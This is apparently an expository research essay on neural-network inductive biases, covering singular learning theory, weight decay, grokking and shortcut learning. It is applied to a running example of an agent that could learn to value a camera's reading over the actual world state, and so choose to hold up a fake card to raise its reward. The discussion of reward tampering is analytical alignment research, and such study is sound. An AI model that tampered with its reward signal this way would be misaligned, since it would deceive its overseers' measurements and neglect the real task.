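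Functions that generalise as well as the ones SGD finds must therefore occupy only a small part of the parameter space that fits those 16 images. Wider networks improved SGD but not guess and check, while extra depth affected both similarly. On this evidence, the parameter-function map accounts for some of the preference for functions that generalise well, and gradient descent adds to it. The tests used small networks and very few images, and the results could differ with larger training sets.

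Theory has not settled how much gradient descent adds. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that recover a hidden table of numbers by multiplying tables of weights together. They proved that when these networks are very wide, guess and check does no better on new data than ignoring the training data. They also proved that, under somewhat narrower conditions, guess and check becomes perfect on new data when the networks are very deep. Gradient descent did well in both cases in their experiments.

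For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more encouraging result about weights drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, can explain the data, but the actual network is W wide and D deep. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

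The small network leaves most of the large one's weights free to vary, so a vast number of large networks compute nearly the same function. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, their product is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Here a function is simple if a small network can compute it, however long it would be as a program. The guarantee weakens as the large network gets wider. It applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover a card that first appears after training.

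### A preference that grows with the data

In the odds formula for S and W, data that fit both hypotheses equally well change nothing. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, shows how such data can still change the odds between two solutions inside a network. It treats each solution as a region of parameter space and gives the region a *free energy*, approximately

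F = n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient. The probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F), so lower free energy is better.

The second term comes from how much of the nearby parameter space has almost the same loss as the solution. The share with a loss within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Training on n examples rules out weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n, so the remaining share is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that share is λ × log n.

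A single weight shows what the coefficient measures. If the loss is w², then λ is 1/2, and the loss stays below one millionth only if w is within 0.001 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, then λ is 1/4, and w can be as far as about 0.032 from zero. The second solution is *degenerate*, meaning its weight can move further before the loss rises noticeably. Its range is about 32 times as wide as the first solution's at a tolerance of one millionth, and 1,000 times as wide at one trillionth. More data tightens the tolerance, so the more degenerate solution's range grows relative to the other's.

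Suppose two solutions fit equally well but their learning coefficients differ by 5. After a million examples, their free energies differ by 5 × log(1,000,000), or about 69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the odds are 10^30 to 1 in favour of the solution with the lower coefficient. After 1,000 examples, the odds are 10^15 to 1.

This is consistent with the odds formula, which compares two fixed hypotheses. A region also contains weights that almost compute the hypothesis, and each new example rules out some of these near misses. The less degenerate solution loses its near misses faster. In the seven-input experiments the growth would stop, because regions of weights compute exactly the same table and data can't rule any of them out.

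Errors in the reward can overcome this lead, as they can a fixed head start. Suppose the world-state hypothesis has the lower coefficient by 5, but the camera's occasional misreadings add 0.0001 nats per example to its loss. After 100,000 examples the added loss is 10 nats, against a lead of about 58. The two hypotheses are level after about 670,000 examples, and after a million the signal hypothesis is 31 nats ahead. The 5 and the 0.0001 are invented, but the order of events doesn't depend on them, because the added loss grows in proportion to the number of examples and the lead grows only with its logarithm.

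In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, agrees that degeneracy from rescaling ReLU weights would be uninteresting on its own. He thinks the theory matters because different regions of parameter space can have different kinds of symmetry, which reflect different ways of modelling the data. These could include different models of reward, but the learning coefficients of the two reward hypotheses are unknown. The formula also describes Bayesian learning in the limit of very large amounts of data, and the post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues against relying too heavily on that limit. Whether gradient descent follows the formula is a separate question, as it was for P(f).

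### From volume back to program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects the size of these regions to program length. His starting point is that a preference for short programs can arise without anyone building it in. Suppose every 100-bit string is a program and all are equally likely. If a program needs only 30 bits, the other 70 are what Bushnaq calls "garbage bits", which can take any value without changing what the program does, so 2^70 strings run it. Only 2^60 strings run a program that needs 40 bits, so the shorter program is 1,024 times likelier, which is the ratio the universal prior would give. Unused or redundant weights in a network could have a similar effect.

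Bushnaq then defines a description length for a particular setting of the weights, w*:

C(w*, ε) = −log2(share of parameter space that matches w* to within ε on every possible input)

A Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings equally likely has a total loss over N predictions of at most

C(w*, ε) + N × ε + the total loss of w*

If one in 2^1000 weight settings matches w*, then C is 1,000 bits, and the learner's total loss is never more than 1,000 bits above that of w*, plus the small term N × ε. The inputs don't have to come from the same source as the training data, so the result also covers a card that appears only later.

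The learning coefficient is less suited to that case because it depends on average loss over the training inputs, and weights that produce opposite responses to a card can have the same average loss. Bushnaq's measure distinguishes them, since two settings of the weights match only if they agree on every input. But it requires an estimate of agreement on inputs the network may never have received, and Bushnaq leaves open how to obtain one in practice.

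The connection to program length is only partly proved. Bushnaq expects that a learner using programs could do nearly as well as one using networks, because a program can simulate a network. He doubts the reverse for networks in general, since some designs cannot run arbitrary programs. Transformers that write out a chain of thought can run them, within limits, but he could not prove the result even for them. The difficulty was ensuring that unused weights, like garbage bits after the end of a program, could take any value without affecting the output.

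### Where the two tables differ

P(f), the Lempel-Ziv measure and Bushnaq's C all describe a network by its table of inputs and outputs. The two reward hypotheses have identical tables on the training data, so the complexity of those rows favours neither. The difference in complexity must come from the rows for inputs outside the training data.

The missing rows depend on the network's inputs. If the box's number and the camera's reading are separate inputs with interchangeable weights, the hypotheses have equal shares of parameter space, as in the two-weight example. If the network receives only the camera's image, the world-state hypothesis needs an exception for cards, which probably makes its table more complex and would favour the signal hypothesis.

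If the card looks exactly like the display, even this difference disappears. The image is the same as a clear view of a box showing 0.9, so a network that sees only the image must give the same answer in both cases. The hypotheses then differ only before the card goes up, in rows where the input includes a proposal to hold it up, and an agent's choice to tamper depends on rows like these.

Random sampling could in principle measure how often networks that fit ordinary training data give each possible output for such a row, but the result might not carry over to trained networks. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD and random sampling both fitted the training images perfectly, and the gap between 96.3% and 82.8% came entirely from inputs outside the training set.

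## Small weights and small circuits

In Peleg and Hein's experiment, gradient descent found better functions than random sampling did, which suggests that gradient descent adds its own bias. One long-standing proposal is that it favours small weights.

The *weight norm* measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is usually the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with the two weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If that fraction is 0.01%, a weight that the data never push back up loses half its size in about 7,000 steps. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

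total loss = training loss + (λ / 2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the decay. Among functions that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest total loss.

Gradient descent can favour small weights even without the penalty. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, recall a standard result about linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Many settings of the weights may fit the data, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. This happens because each step moves the weights only in directions that change predictions on the training examples, and movement in any other direction would increase the norm without improving the fit.

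When a classifier is trained without weight decay, its weights keep growing, because further training can always lower the usual loss by making correct answers more confident. *ImpMIA* (2025) restates a theorem about the relative sizes of these weights, which applies to ReLU networks in which scaling all the weights together only rescales the output. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, the proportions among its weights approach those of a network that meets the usual mathematical conditions for having the smallest weights that classify every example by a given margin. Meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee that the weights are the smallest possible, so smaller ones might exist.

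### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two inputs shows what a preference for small weights does to the box and the camera. Suppose the signal feature is three times the number the camera reads, and the world-state feature is just the number on the box. With weights u and v, the model predicts

reward = u × (3 × camera's number) + v × (box's number)

While the view is clear, both numbers equal the reward, so any weights with 3u + v = 1 fit perfectly. These include the signal hypothesis (u = 1/3, v = 0), the world-state hypothesis (u = 0, v = 1), and infinitely many blends between them.

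Start both weights at zero and train on an example in which the box shows 1. Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the feature, so u always moves three times as far as v. With a learning rate of 0.05:

| Step | u | v | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
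| Limit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

In the limit, the signal contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the prediction and the world state contributes 0.1. The signal's contribution is nine times as large because its feature and its weight are each three times as large.

This blend is also the fit with the smallest norm. Its squared weights add up to 0.1, compared with 0.111 for the pure signal hypothesis and 1 for the pure world-state hypothesis. The blend's sum is lowest because squaring penalises one large weight more than two smaller weights that together produce the same output.

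If a card reading 0.9 is in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, the trained model predicts a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, which matches neither hypothesis. An agent using this model to choose between improving the world and holding up a card that reads 1 would expect a reward of 0.94 from the card. It would therefore choose the card unless it could get the box itself above 0.94.

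The scale of 3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the features had equal scales, each would supply half the prediction. If the world-state feature had the scale of 3 instead, it would supply 90%. In a deep network, the scale of each feature would depend on what the earlier layers do with the input.

The starting point matters too. A model that starts with u at 0 and v at 1 already fits the data perfectly, so plain gradient descent leaves it there, and its weights still match the world-state hypothesis. Weight decay, however, gradually moves the weights along the line of perfect fits towards 0.3 and 0.1. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the model is halfway there after about 7,000 steps, and the signal already supplies 45% of its prediction. Its predictions on clear views hardly change during this shift, so the training loss would not show that how the agent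 models reward had changed.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reports the same movement in a model with three weights, trained on the single example that three inputs of 1 should give 3. From every starting point, the model quickly reached a perfect fit and then moved straight to the perfect fit with the smallest weights, all three near 1. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) found the two stages in a ReLU network with 100 hidden units. The training loss fell almost to zero early on. The norm of the weights began to fall only much later, and performance on new data improved as it fell.

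### Storing a program in the pattern of weights

In the linear model, the smallest-norm fit has no obvious connection with a short description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks there is a close connection. The networks are transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, with as much working space as they need, and every weight is a multiple of some fixed unit δ. Let θ be the list of weights and let p be 1 or more. Then, for networks that compute a function f,

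smallest possible (sum of |θ_i|^p) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Setting p to 2 gives the squared norm.

Because the unit δ is fixed, every non-zero weight must be at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. The theorem is therefore mainly about how many non-zero weights a network needs.

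One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If a network has N non-zero weights and every unit with no non-zero incoming weights is removed, no table of weights needs more than about N rows or columns. A program can then list the non-zero weights row by row, using log2 N bits to give each one's column. With 1,000 non-zero weights, that is about 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in all. The program must also store the weights' values and the number of non-zero weights in each row, but the space these take grows more slowly than the list of positions. Adding a fixed program that simulates any network from its list gives a program for f of roughly N × log2 N bits. The shortest program for f, whose length is K, can't be longer than this, so N must be at least about K / log2 K.

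The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program's text in the positions of the non-zero weights. A table with 64 rows and 64 columns has 4,096 positions, so the position of a single non-zero weight can record 12 bits. Musat uses a much larger table in which every weight is either 0 or δ. About n / log2 n non-zero weights can be arranged in enough ways to give every n-bit program its own arrangement. A small circuit steps through the table with a row counter and a column counter to recover the text, and the rest of the network runs it. For very long programs, these extra parts are negligible compared with the table.

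The two halves give the same value, which links weight decay to the universal prior. For a million-bit program, each non-zero weight stands for about 20 bits, so a penalty of about 20 bits per non-zero weight makes the total loss resemble the two-part description length that Shaw and colleagues used. Musat proves that, in the limit of very complex tasks, the best possible weights under a suitably chosen penalty compress the data almost as well as the best explanation under the universal prior.

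The result covers only the best possible weights. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds them, which was the difficulty in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. It also requires a looped network, because a network that runs each layer once can't carry out an arbitrary program. Musat expects the theorem to extend to most looped designs, and counts writing out a chain of thought as another form of looping.

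The theorem also doesn't imply that random weights behave like random programs. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network has too few connections to produce any output. Musat calls this evidence partial, because networks with a growing number of non-zero weights might still favour simple programs for another reason. The result contrasts with the findings on P(f), which came from networks without loops.

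### Ten thousand bits of uncertainty

Even with perfect training, the theorem would be too imprecise to compare reward hypotheses of similar complexity. The ratio of its two sides approaches 1, but the difference between them can keep growing. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's world model and reward takes a million bits, and the formula is accurate to 1%. The uncertainty is then 10,000 bits, so if the two reward hypotheses differ by 20 bits, the formula can't be used to tell which has the smaller norm.

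Taken at face value, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights for a million-bit program, and about one more weight for an extra 20 bits. The details of how a network does its arithmetic could easily change the count by more than that.

Assuming an accuracy of 1% is also generous. By the formulas in Musat's proof, the table for a million-bit program has about 2,500 rows and columns and needs about 375,000 non-zero weights, over seven times the 50,000. For the number of non-zero weights to come within 1% of the theorem's value, the program's length would have to be a number with about 1,500 digits. A cleverer construction might approach the limit sooner, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

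Training could still favour one of the two hypotheses. Two networks that share a world model might differ in a few weights, and weight decay would act on that difference however large the shared part was. But predicting which hypothesis it would favour requires comparing the actual networks, because program length is too coarse a measure.

### The size of a circuit

Most networks don't loop, so the size of a *circuit* is a closer counterpart to program length for them. A circuit's size is the number of simple operations wired together to compute a function. A short program can use a loop to repeat one instruction a thousand times, but a circuit has to include that instruction a thousand times. Measuring simplicity by circuit size therefore penalises long computations as well as long programs.

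Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT operations, and they approximate the network's output to within some error ε. Jacot doesn't use the ordinary weight norm. In its simplest form, the measure is

R = sum over all weights of (size of the weight × how strongly the output responds to it)

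A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to R. If R is small, one can delete most of the connections at random, rescale the rest, and keep the output almost unchanged. About R² / ε² connections are enough, which gives a small circuit. A second construction goes the other way, combining circuits of increasing accuracy into a residual network whose R is not too large. (The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of R.)

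The two constructions match less closely than Musat's. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size, so minimising R in place of circuit size is only guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 1,000 operations, the guarantee would allow one with a million. The circuits needed for the two reward hypotheses might differ by only a few hundred operations, so this result can't be used to rank them either.

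Jacot's measure also favours functions whose output changes smoothly with the input. A circuit can produce a sudden jump with a single comparison, but a network may need large weights to do so. This might count against the world-state hypothesis if an agent had to recognise cards from tiny visual differences, because its estimate of the reward would have to change sharply between two nearly identical images. The preference for smoothness would matter little if the card were obvious.

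Jacot argues that these results could explain why deep networks generalise well, but has not proved that training minimises R. Ordinary weight decay penalises a different quantity from R, because it does not account for how strongly the output responds to each weight.

### Memorising and generalising circuits

The best-known experiments on weight norm concern *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer new ones. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this as a competition between two circuits in the network, one that memorises the answers and one that calculates them. They use "circuit" to mean any internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers, rather than a diagram of AND and OR operations.

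"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls a circuit *efficient* if it gives confident answers with a small weight norm. The training loss rewards confidence, which takes larger weights, while weight decay penalises larger weights. A more efficient circuit gets more confidence from the same weight norm, so training strengthens it and weakens less efficient ones. Grokking happens when a circuit that memorises the answers is quicker to learn than one that calculates them, but less efficient. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts its weight norm to the calculating circuit.

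The main task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Varma and colleagues trained small transformers on some of the possible sums and tested them on the rest. They measured the efficiency of memorising by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. These networks needed a larger norm as the number of examples grew, while networks that calculated the sums needed the same norm for any number of examples. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than calculating below some critical amount of data.

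This led to two predictions, which experiments confirmed. When the researchers took a network that had already learned to calculate and trained it further on a small subset of the sums, it went back to memorising, and its accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on new sums, as a lasting mixture of the two circuits would produce.

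More data make memorising less efficient, but as long as the view is clear, they make neither reward hypothesis less efficient, so an initial difference in efficiency between the two hypotheses would persist. Wrong rewards would make the world-state hypothesis less efficient, because the network would have to memorise them as exceptions.

Varma and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of two competing circuits, in which the more efficient circuit either gets all the strength or shares it with the other, depending on how fast a circuit's output grows as its weights grow. The signal can predict the reward alone with a norm of 1/3, while the world state needs a norm of 1. If the output grows in proportion to the weights, as in a model with one layer, minimising the total of squared weights gives 90% of the strength to the signal and 10% to the world state, as before. If the output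 grows with the square of the weights, as in a separate two-layer circuit for each feature, minimising that total gives all the strength to the signal. A deeper network might therefore come closer to relying on a single hypothesis than the linear model does.

### Whether the norm is the cause

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and suspected that gradient descent has another bias that acts in the same direction. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which a network trained without weight decay learned modular addition even though its norm was increasing. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same result and concludes that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

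Other results suggest that the weight norm matters. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained five networks of the same width but different designs, and all began to generalise at a similar average weight size. The activation function changed how quickly they reached that size.

That could still be a coincidence of timing, since the weights might shrink only after the network finds a better solution. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm fixed. Their networks learned modular addition at every norm tried within a moderate range around the usual one, but the time they took to generalise grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. The norm seems to control when these small networks generalise, rather than whether they do.

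Layer normalisation, which many language models use, altered the effect because its rescaling loosens the link between the size of the weights and the function they compute. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests a different cause, the size of each update relative to the weights it changes. Smaller weights make each update relatively larger, so weight decay could help by speeding up change instead of by favouring small solutions.

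D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for larger networks in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023). They trained image classifiers that ended with the same norm and training loss but made different numbers of errors on new images, depending on the learning rate used earlier. For language models that see their training text about once, they found that weight decay acts like a change in the learning rate. In their view, weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer".

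Weight decay does affect what a language model learns, though. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models initially trained with stronger decay improved more when they were later trained on specific tasks. Stronger decay also made different kinds of input easier to separate with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues did not test anything like the cards and displays, but if this second result applied to them, stronger decay could make the exception for cards easier to express, which would favour the world-state hypothesis.

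### Which norm training makes small

Even if training does favour small weights, which solution it favours depends on how size is measured. With the two features, minimising the sum of squares gave a blend. Minimising the sum of absolute sizes gives the pure signal hypothesis, which needs a total of only 1/3, compared with 0.4 for the blend and 1 for the world-state hypothesis. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that penalising the sum of absolute sizes also produces grokking, and that the Euclidean norm can rise while it happens. They also found that deeper linear networks move towards solutions with few non-zero weights even without a penalty.

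A small calculation shows how depth could do this. Suppose u and v are each the square of a number that gradient descent trains, and both start at 0.001. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the signal's early lead compounds. With very small steps, the signal ends up supplying about 99.3% of the prediction instead of 90%.

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Xie and Li (2024) show in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that, without noise, AdamW behaves much like a method that moves every weight up or down by the same amount. If u and v started at zero, they would then grow together until both reached 0.25, the fit that keeps the largest weight as small as possible.

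| How the model reaches its fit | u | v | Share from the signal | Prediction with a card reading 0.9 and the box at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps for both weights, from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.775 |
| Gradient descent from zero, or the smallest sum of squares | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.85 |
| Gradient descent on squared numbers, from a small start | 0.331 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.897 |
| Smallest sum of absolute sizes | 0.333 | 0 | 100% | 0.9 |

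Xie and Li also prove that if AdamW uses all the training data at every step and converges, no weight in the solution is larger than 1 divided by the strength of the decay. At a strength of 0.1, the limit is 10. Every fit in the table and the pure world-state hypothesis are well within this limit, so it rules out none of them.

Razin and Cohen go further and give a case that no norm can explain. The task is to fill in a table with two rows and two columns when three of the entries are known:

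| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | x | 1 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

The network represents the table as the product of two or more tables of weights, and gradient descent trains it without weight decay. With a probability of at least one half over random starting weights, x grows without limit as the fit improves. Any preference for a small table would instead keep x within some fixed range, and minimising the usual norms would make it 0.

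This happens because the matrix's *determinant* can't change sign during training. The determinant is x times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. In half of the random starts it is positive, so it stays positive. As the network learns the known entries, the product of the other two approaches 1, so x times the bottom-right entry has to stay above about 1. But the bottom-right entry is approaching 0, which forces x towards infinity.

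Although the table gets larger, it also gets simpler, because its two rows become almost exact multiples of each other. It approaches a table of *rank* 1, which a single row and a list of multipliers can describe. Razin and Cohen suggest that a preference for low rank may explain better than any norm what gradient descent learns. In the two-feature model, however, the weights form a single row, which has rank 1 whether it uses the signal, the world state or a blend of both.

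## Which features gradient descent learns first

No measure of the weights' size explains where training ends in Razin and Cohen's example, so it makes sense to look at how training gets there. Gradient descent fits some patterns in the data early and others late, and it may never learn a late one if the early ones already account for the training examples. A *feature* is any property of the input that helps to predict the answer, and by this standard it is simple if gradient descent learns it early. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists order of learning among several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. For example, a rule that a very short program can compute can be among the last things a network learns.

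### Smooth patterns before fine detail

*Spectral bias* is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on a sum of ten waves of equal height, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the slower waves first, and did so again when the waves had different heights. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) points out that the training loss can almost stop falling before the network has learned the most rapidly varying parts of a function.

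In a photograph, the low frequencies are broad areas of light and colour, and the high frequencies are edges and fine texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, relied on low-frequency shortcuts in every training run, each from a different random start. It could learn from the fine detail once the researchers removed the competing low frequencies.

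In the box example, if a rule distinguishes a real display from a convincing card, its output has to change abruptly between two similar images. Spectral bias would make the network learn such a rule later than a smoother one.

### Two features that share one error

A short equation shows why one feature gets ahead of another. Take the linear model of the box and the camera again, and let s be a feature's scale and η the learning rate. On an example where the reward is 1, and with very small steps,

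growth rate of a feature's contribution = η × s² × error

A feature's scale affects both how fast its weight moves and how much each movement changes the prediction, so if one feature has three times the scale of another, its contribution to the prediction grows nine times as fast. Both features are trained on the same error, so as the faster one reduces that error, the other slows down, and both stop when the error reaches zero. This is why the camera's number supplies 90% of the prediction in the smallest-norm blend.

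Features that vary independently don't compete in this way, but the network still learns them at different speeds. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate these speeds for very wide networks using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how far a training step on one example moves the prediction on another. The kernel divides the training data into separate patterns, each with a number called an eigenvalue. The error in each pattern shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is nine times another, the error in the slower pattern has fallen by only 40% when the error in the faster one has fallen by 99%. In some networks the smooth patterns have the large eigenvalues, and *Spectral methods* (2026) gives this as an explanation of spectral bias.

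*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for how learning one feature can hinder the learning of a slower, competing one. It considered a class that could be identified by either of two features, one common and one rare. In one setting, the trained network gave an example with only the rare feature at most a 72% probability of belonging to the class.

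Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that never quite reaches zero. Each example pushes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. With two classes, that probability starts at about 50%. Once it has fallen to 0.1%, the push on every feature is 500 times weaker.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points on a plane. At first, a curved boundary separated the two classes best. Shifting the points slightly made a straight boundary just possible, and the network then used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to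 restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did restore it, because the network could no longer become so confident based on a single feature.

### A simple feature beside 49 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how completely a network can ignore a useful feature. They made data with 50 features, each of which could perfectly predict which of two labels an example had. One feature was simple, with positive values meaning one label and negative values the other. For each of the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands of values, so a network needed four boundaries to separate the labels.

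To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex ones. The same happened with 249 complex features. When the researchers left the simple feature out of the data, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

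They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

The preference for simple features sometimes reduced accuracy. In another data set, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and every complex feature was right all the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions. Memorising exceptions removes the error that could otherwise have trained a better feature.

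### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that affect whether a network uses it. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the right label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input.

Researchers trained networks on 3,200 lists of 100 numbers, each mixing two features. One, the core feature, predicted the correct label 90% of the time. When the other, the shortcut, was equally predictive but had a larger scale, the networks preferred it. When the shortcut had 64 times the scale but was right only 85% of the time, the networks still relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Deeper networks were more biased towards the larger-scale feature.

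In images, size had a similar effect. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was given images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and it relied more on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. Networks trained to classify birds relied too much on the photograph's background. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made them more accurate when the background was misleading.

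Linear networks showed little of this bias, whereas the larger feature took a 90% share in the linear model of the box and the camera. The difference probably lies in the data. Hermann and colleagues' two features often disagreed, so the data determined how much each should count, and a linear network could give a small feature a large weight to make up for its size. The box and the camera always agree while the view is clear, so those data don't determine how much each should count. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a ReLU network is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

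The order depends on the network's design and training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also used images that combined digits with photographs. Networks with ReLUs relied mostly on the digits, but other activation functions could shift that reliance towards either part of the image.

The choice of optimiser can reverse the preference too. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits that also contained one bright pixel, whose position identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images in which the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one shown. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, while those trained by Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, relied more on the pixel.

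In the linear networks that Dragutinović and colleagues analysed, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. Consistent with this, when they made the pixel brighter, and so the stronger feature, gradient descent did worse than Muon at reading the digits. How an agent first models its reward could therefore depend on its optimiser as well as on what it sees.

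### Functions that change when one bit flips

For inputs made of zeros and ones, researchers often measure simplicity by *sensitivity*. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as

sensitivity = the sum, over all the input bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the output

where the rest of the input is random. A related measure, *degree*, is about how many bits a function combines. Write each bit as +1 or −1 and the function as a sum of products of bits. The degree is the number of bits in the longest product.

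In a small version of the box example, suppose one bit gives the digit the camera sees, a second indicates whether a card is in the way, and a third is some other clue to what the box shows.

| Function | Sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Use the digit (signal hypothesis) | 1 | 1 |
| Use the digit, or the other clue if there is a card (world-state hypothesis) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Take the majority of three bits | 1.5 | 3 |
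| Report whether 20 bits contain an odd number of ones | 20 | 20 |

By either measure, as with shares of parameter space, the signal hypothesis is simpler only because the network sees the box through the camera.

Transformers tend towards functions of low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that when a transformer's weights fit a highly sensitive function, a small change to those weights sharply increases the loss. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, randomly chosen weights almost never give a function for which every input has at least one bit that changes the output when flipped. The bias also persisted after training.

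Noise can strengthen the effect. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean inputs. The transformers learned some functions well, but for many others they settled on a function that predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible and was wrong on the clean data. The best rule for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true one. If the only sign of a card were a faint line at its edge and the camera's images were grainy, the best rule for those images might ignore the line.

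### A short program that is slow to learn

The last function in the table is *parity*, which returns 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A program of a few instructions can compute it by starting at 0 and switching between 0 and 1 each time it reads a 1. The same program works for inputs of any length. It also runs quickly, so parity is simple by a speed prior as well as by program length.

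Gradient descent has difficulty learning parity because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict the output. Given 19 bits of a 20-bit input, you can still only guess, since the last bit can reverse the answer. No single bit, and no group that leaves one out, is correlated with the output. A network that has found part of the rule predicts no better than before, so the gradient provides almost no signal for learning the rest.

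A program that computes the parity of only some input bits must list those bits. The parity of all the bits needs no list, so its program is shorter. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) observes that, in practice, this parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits.

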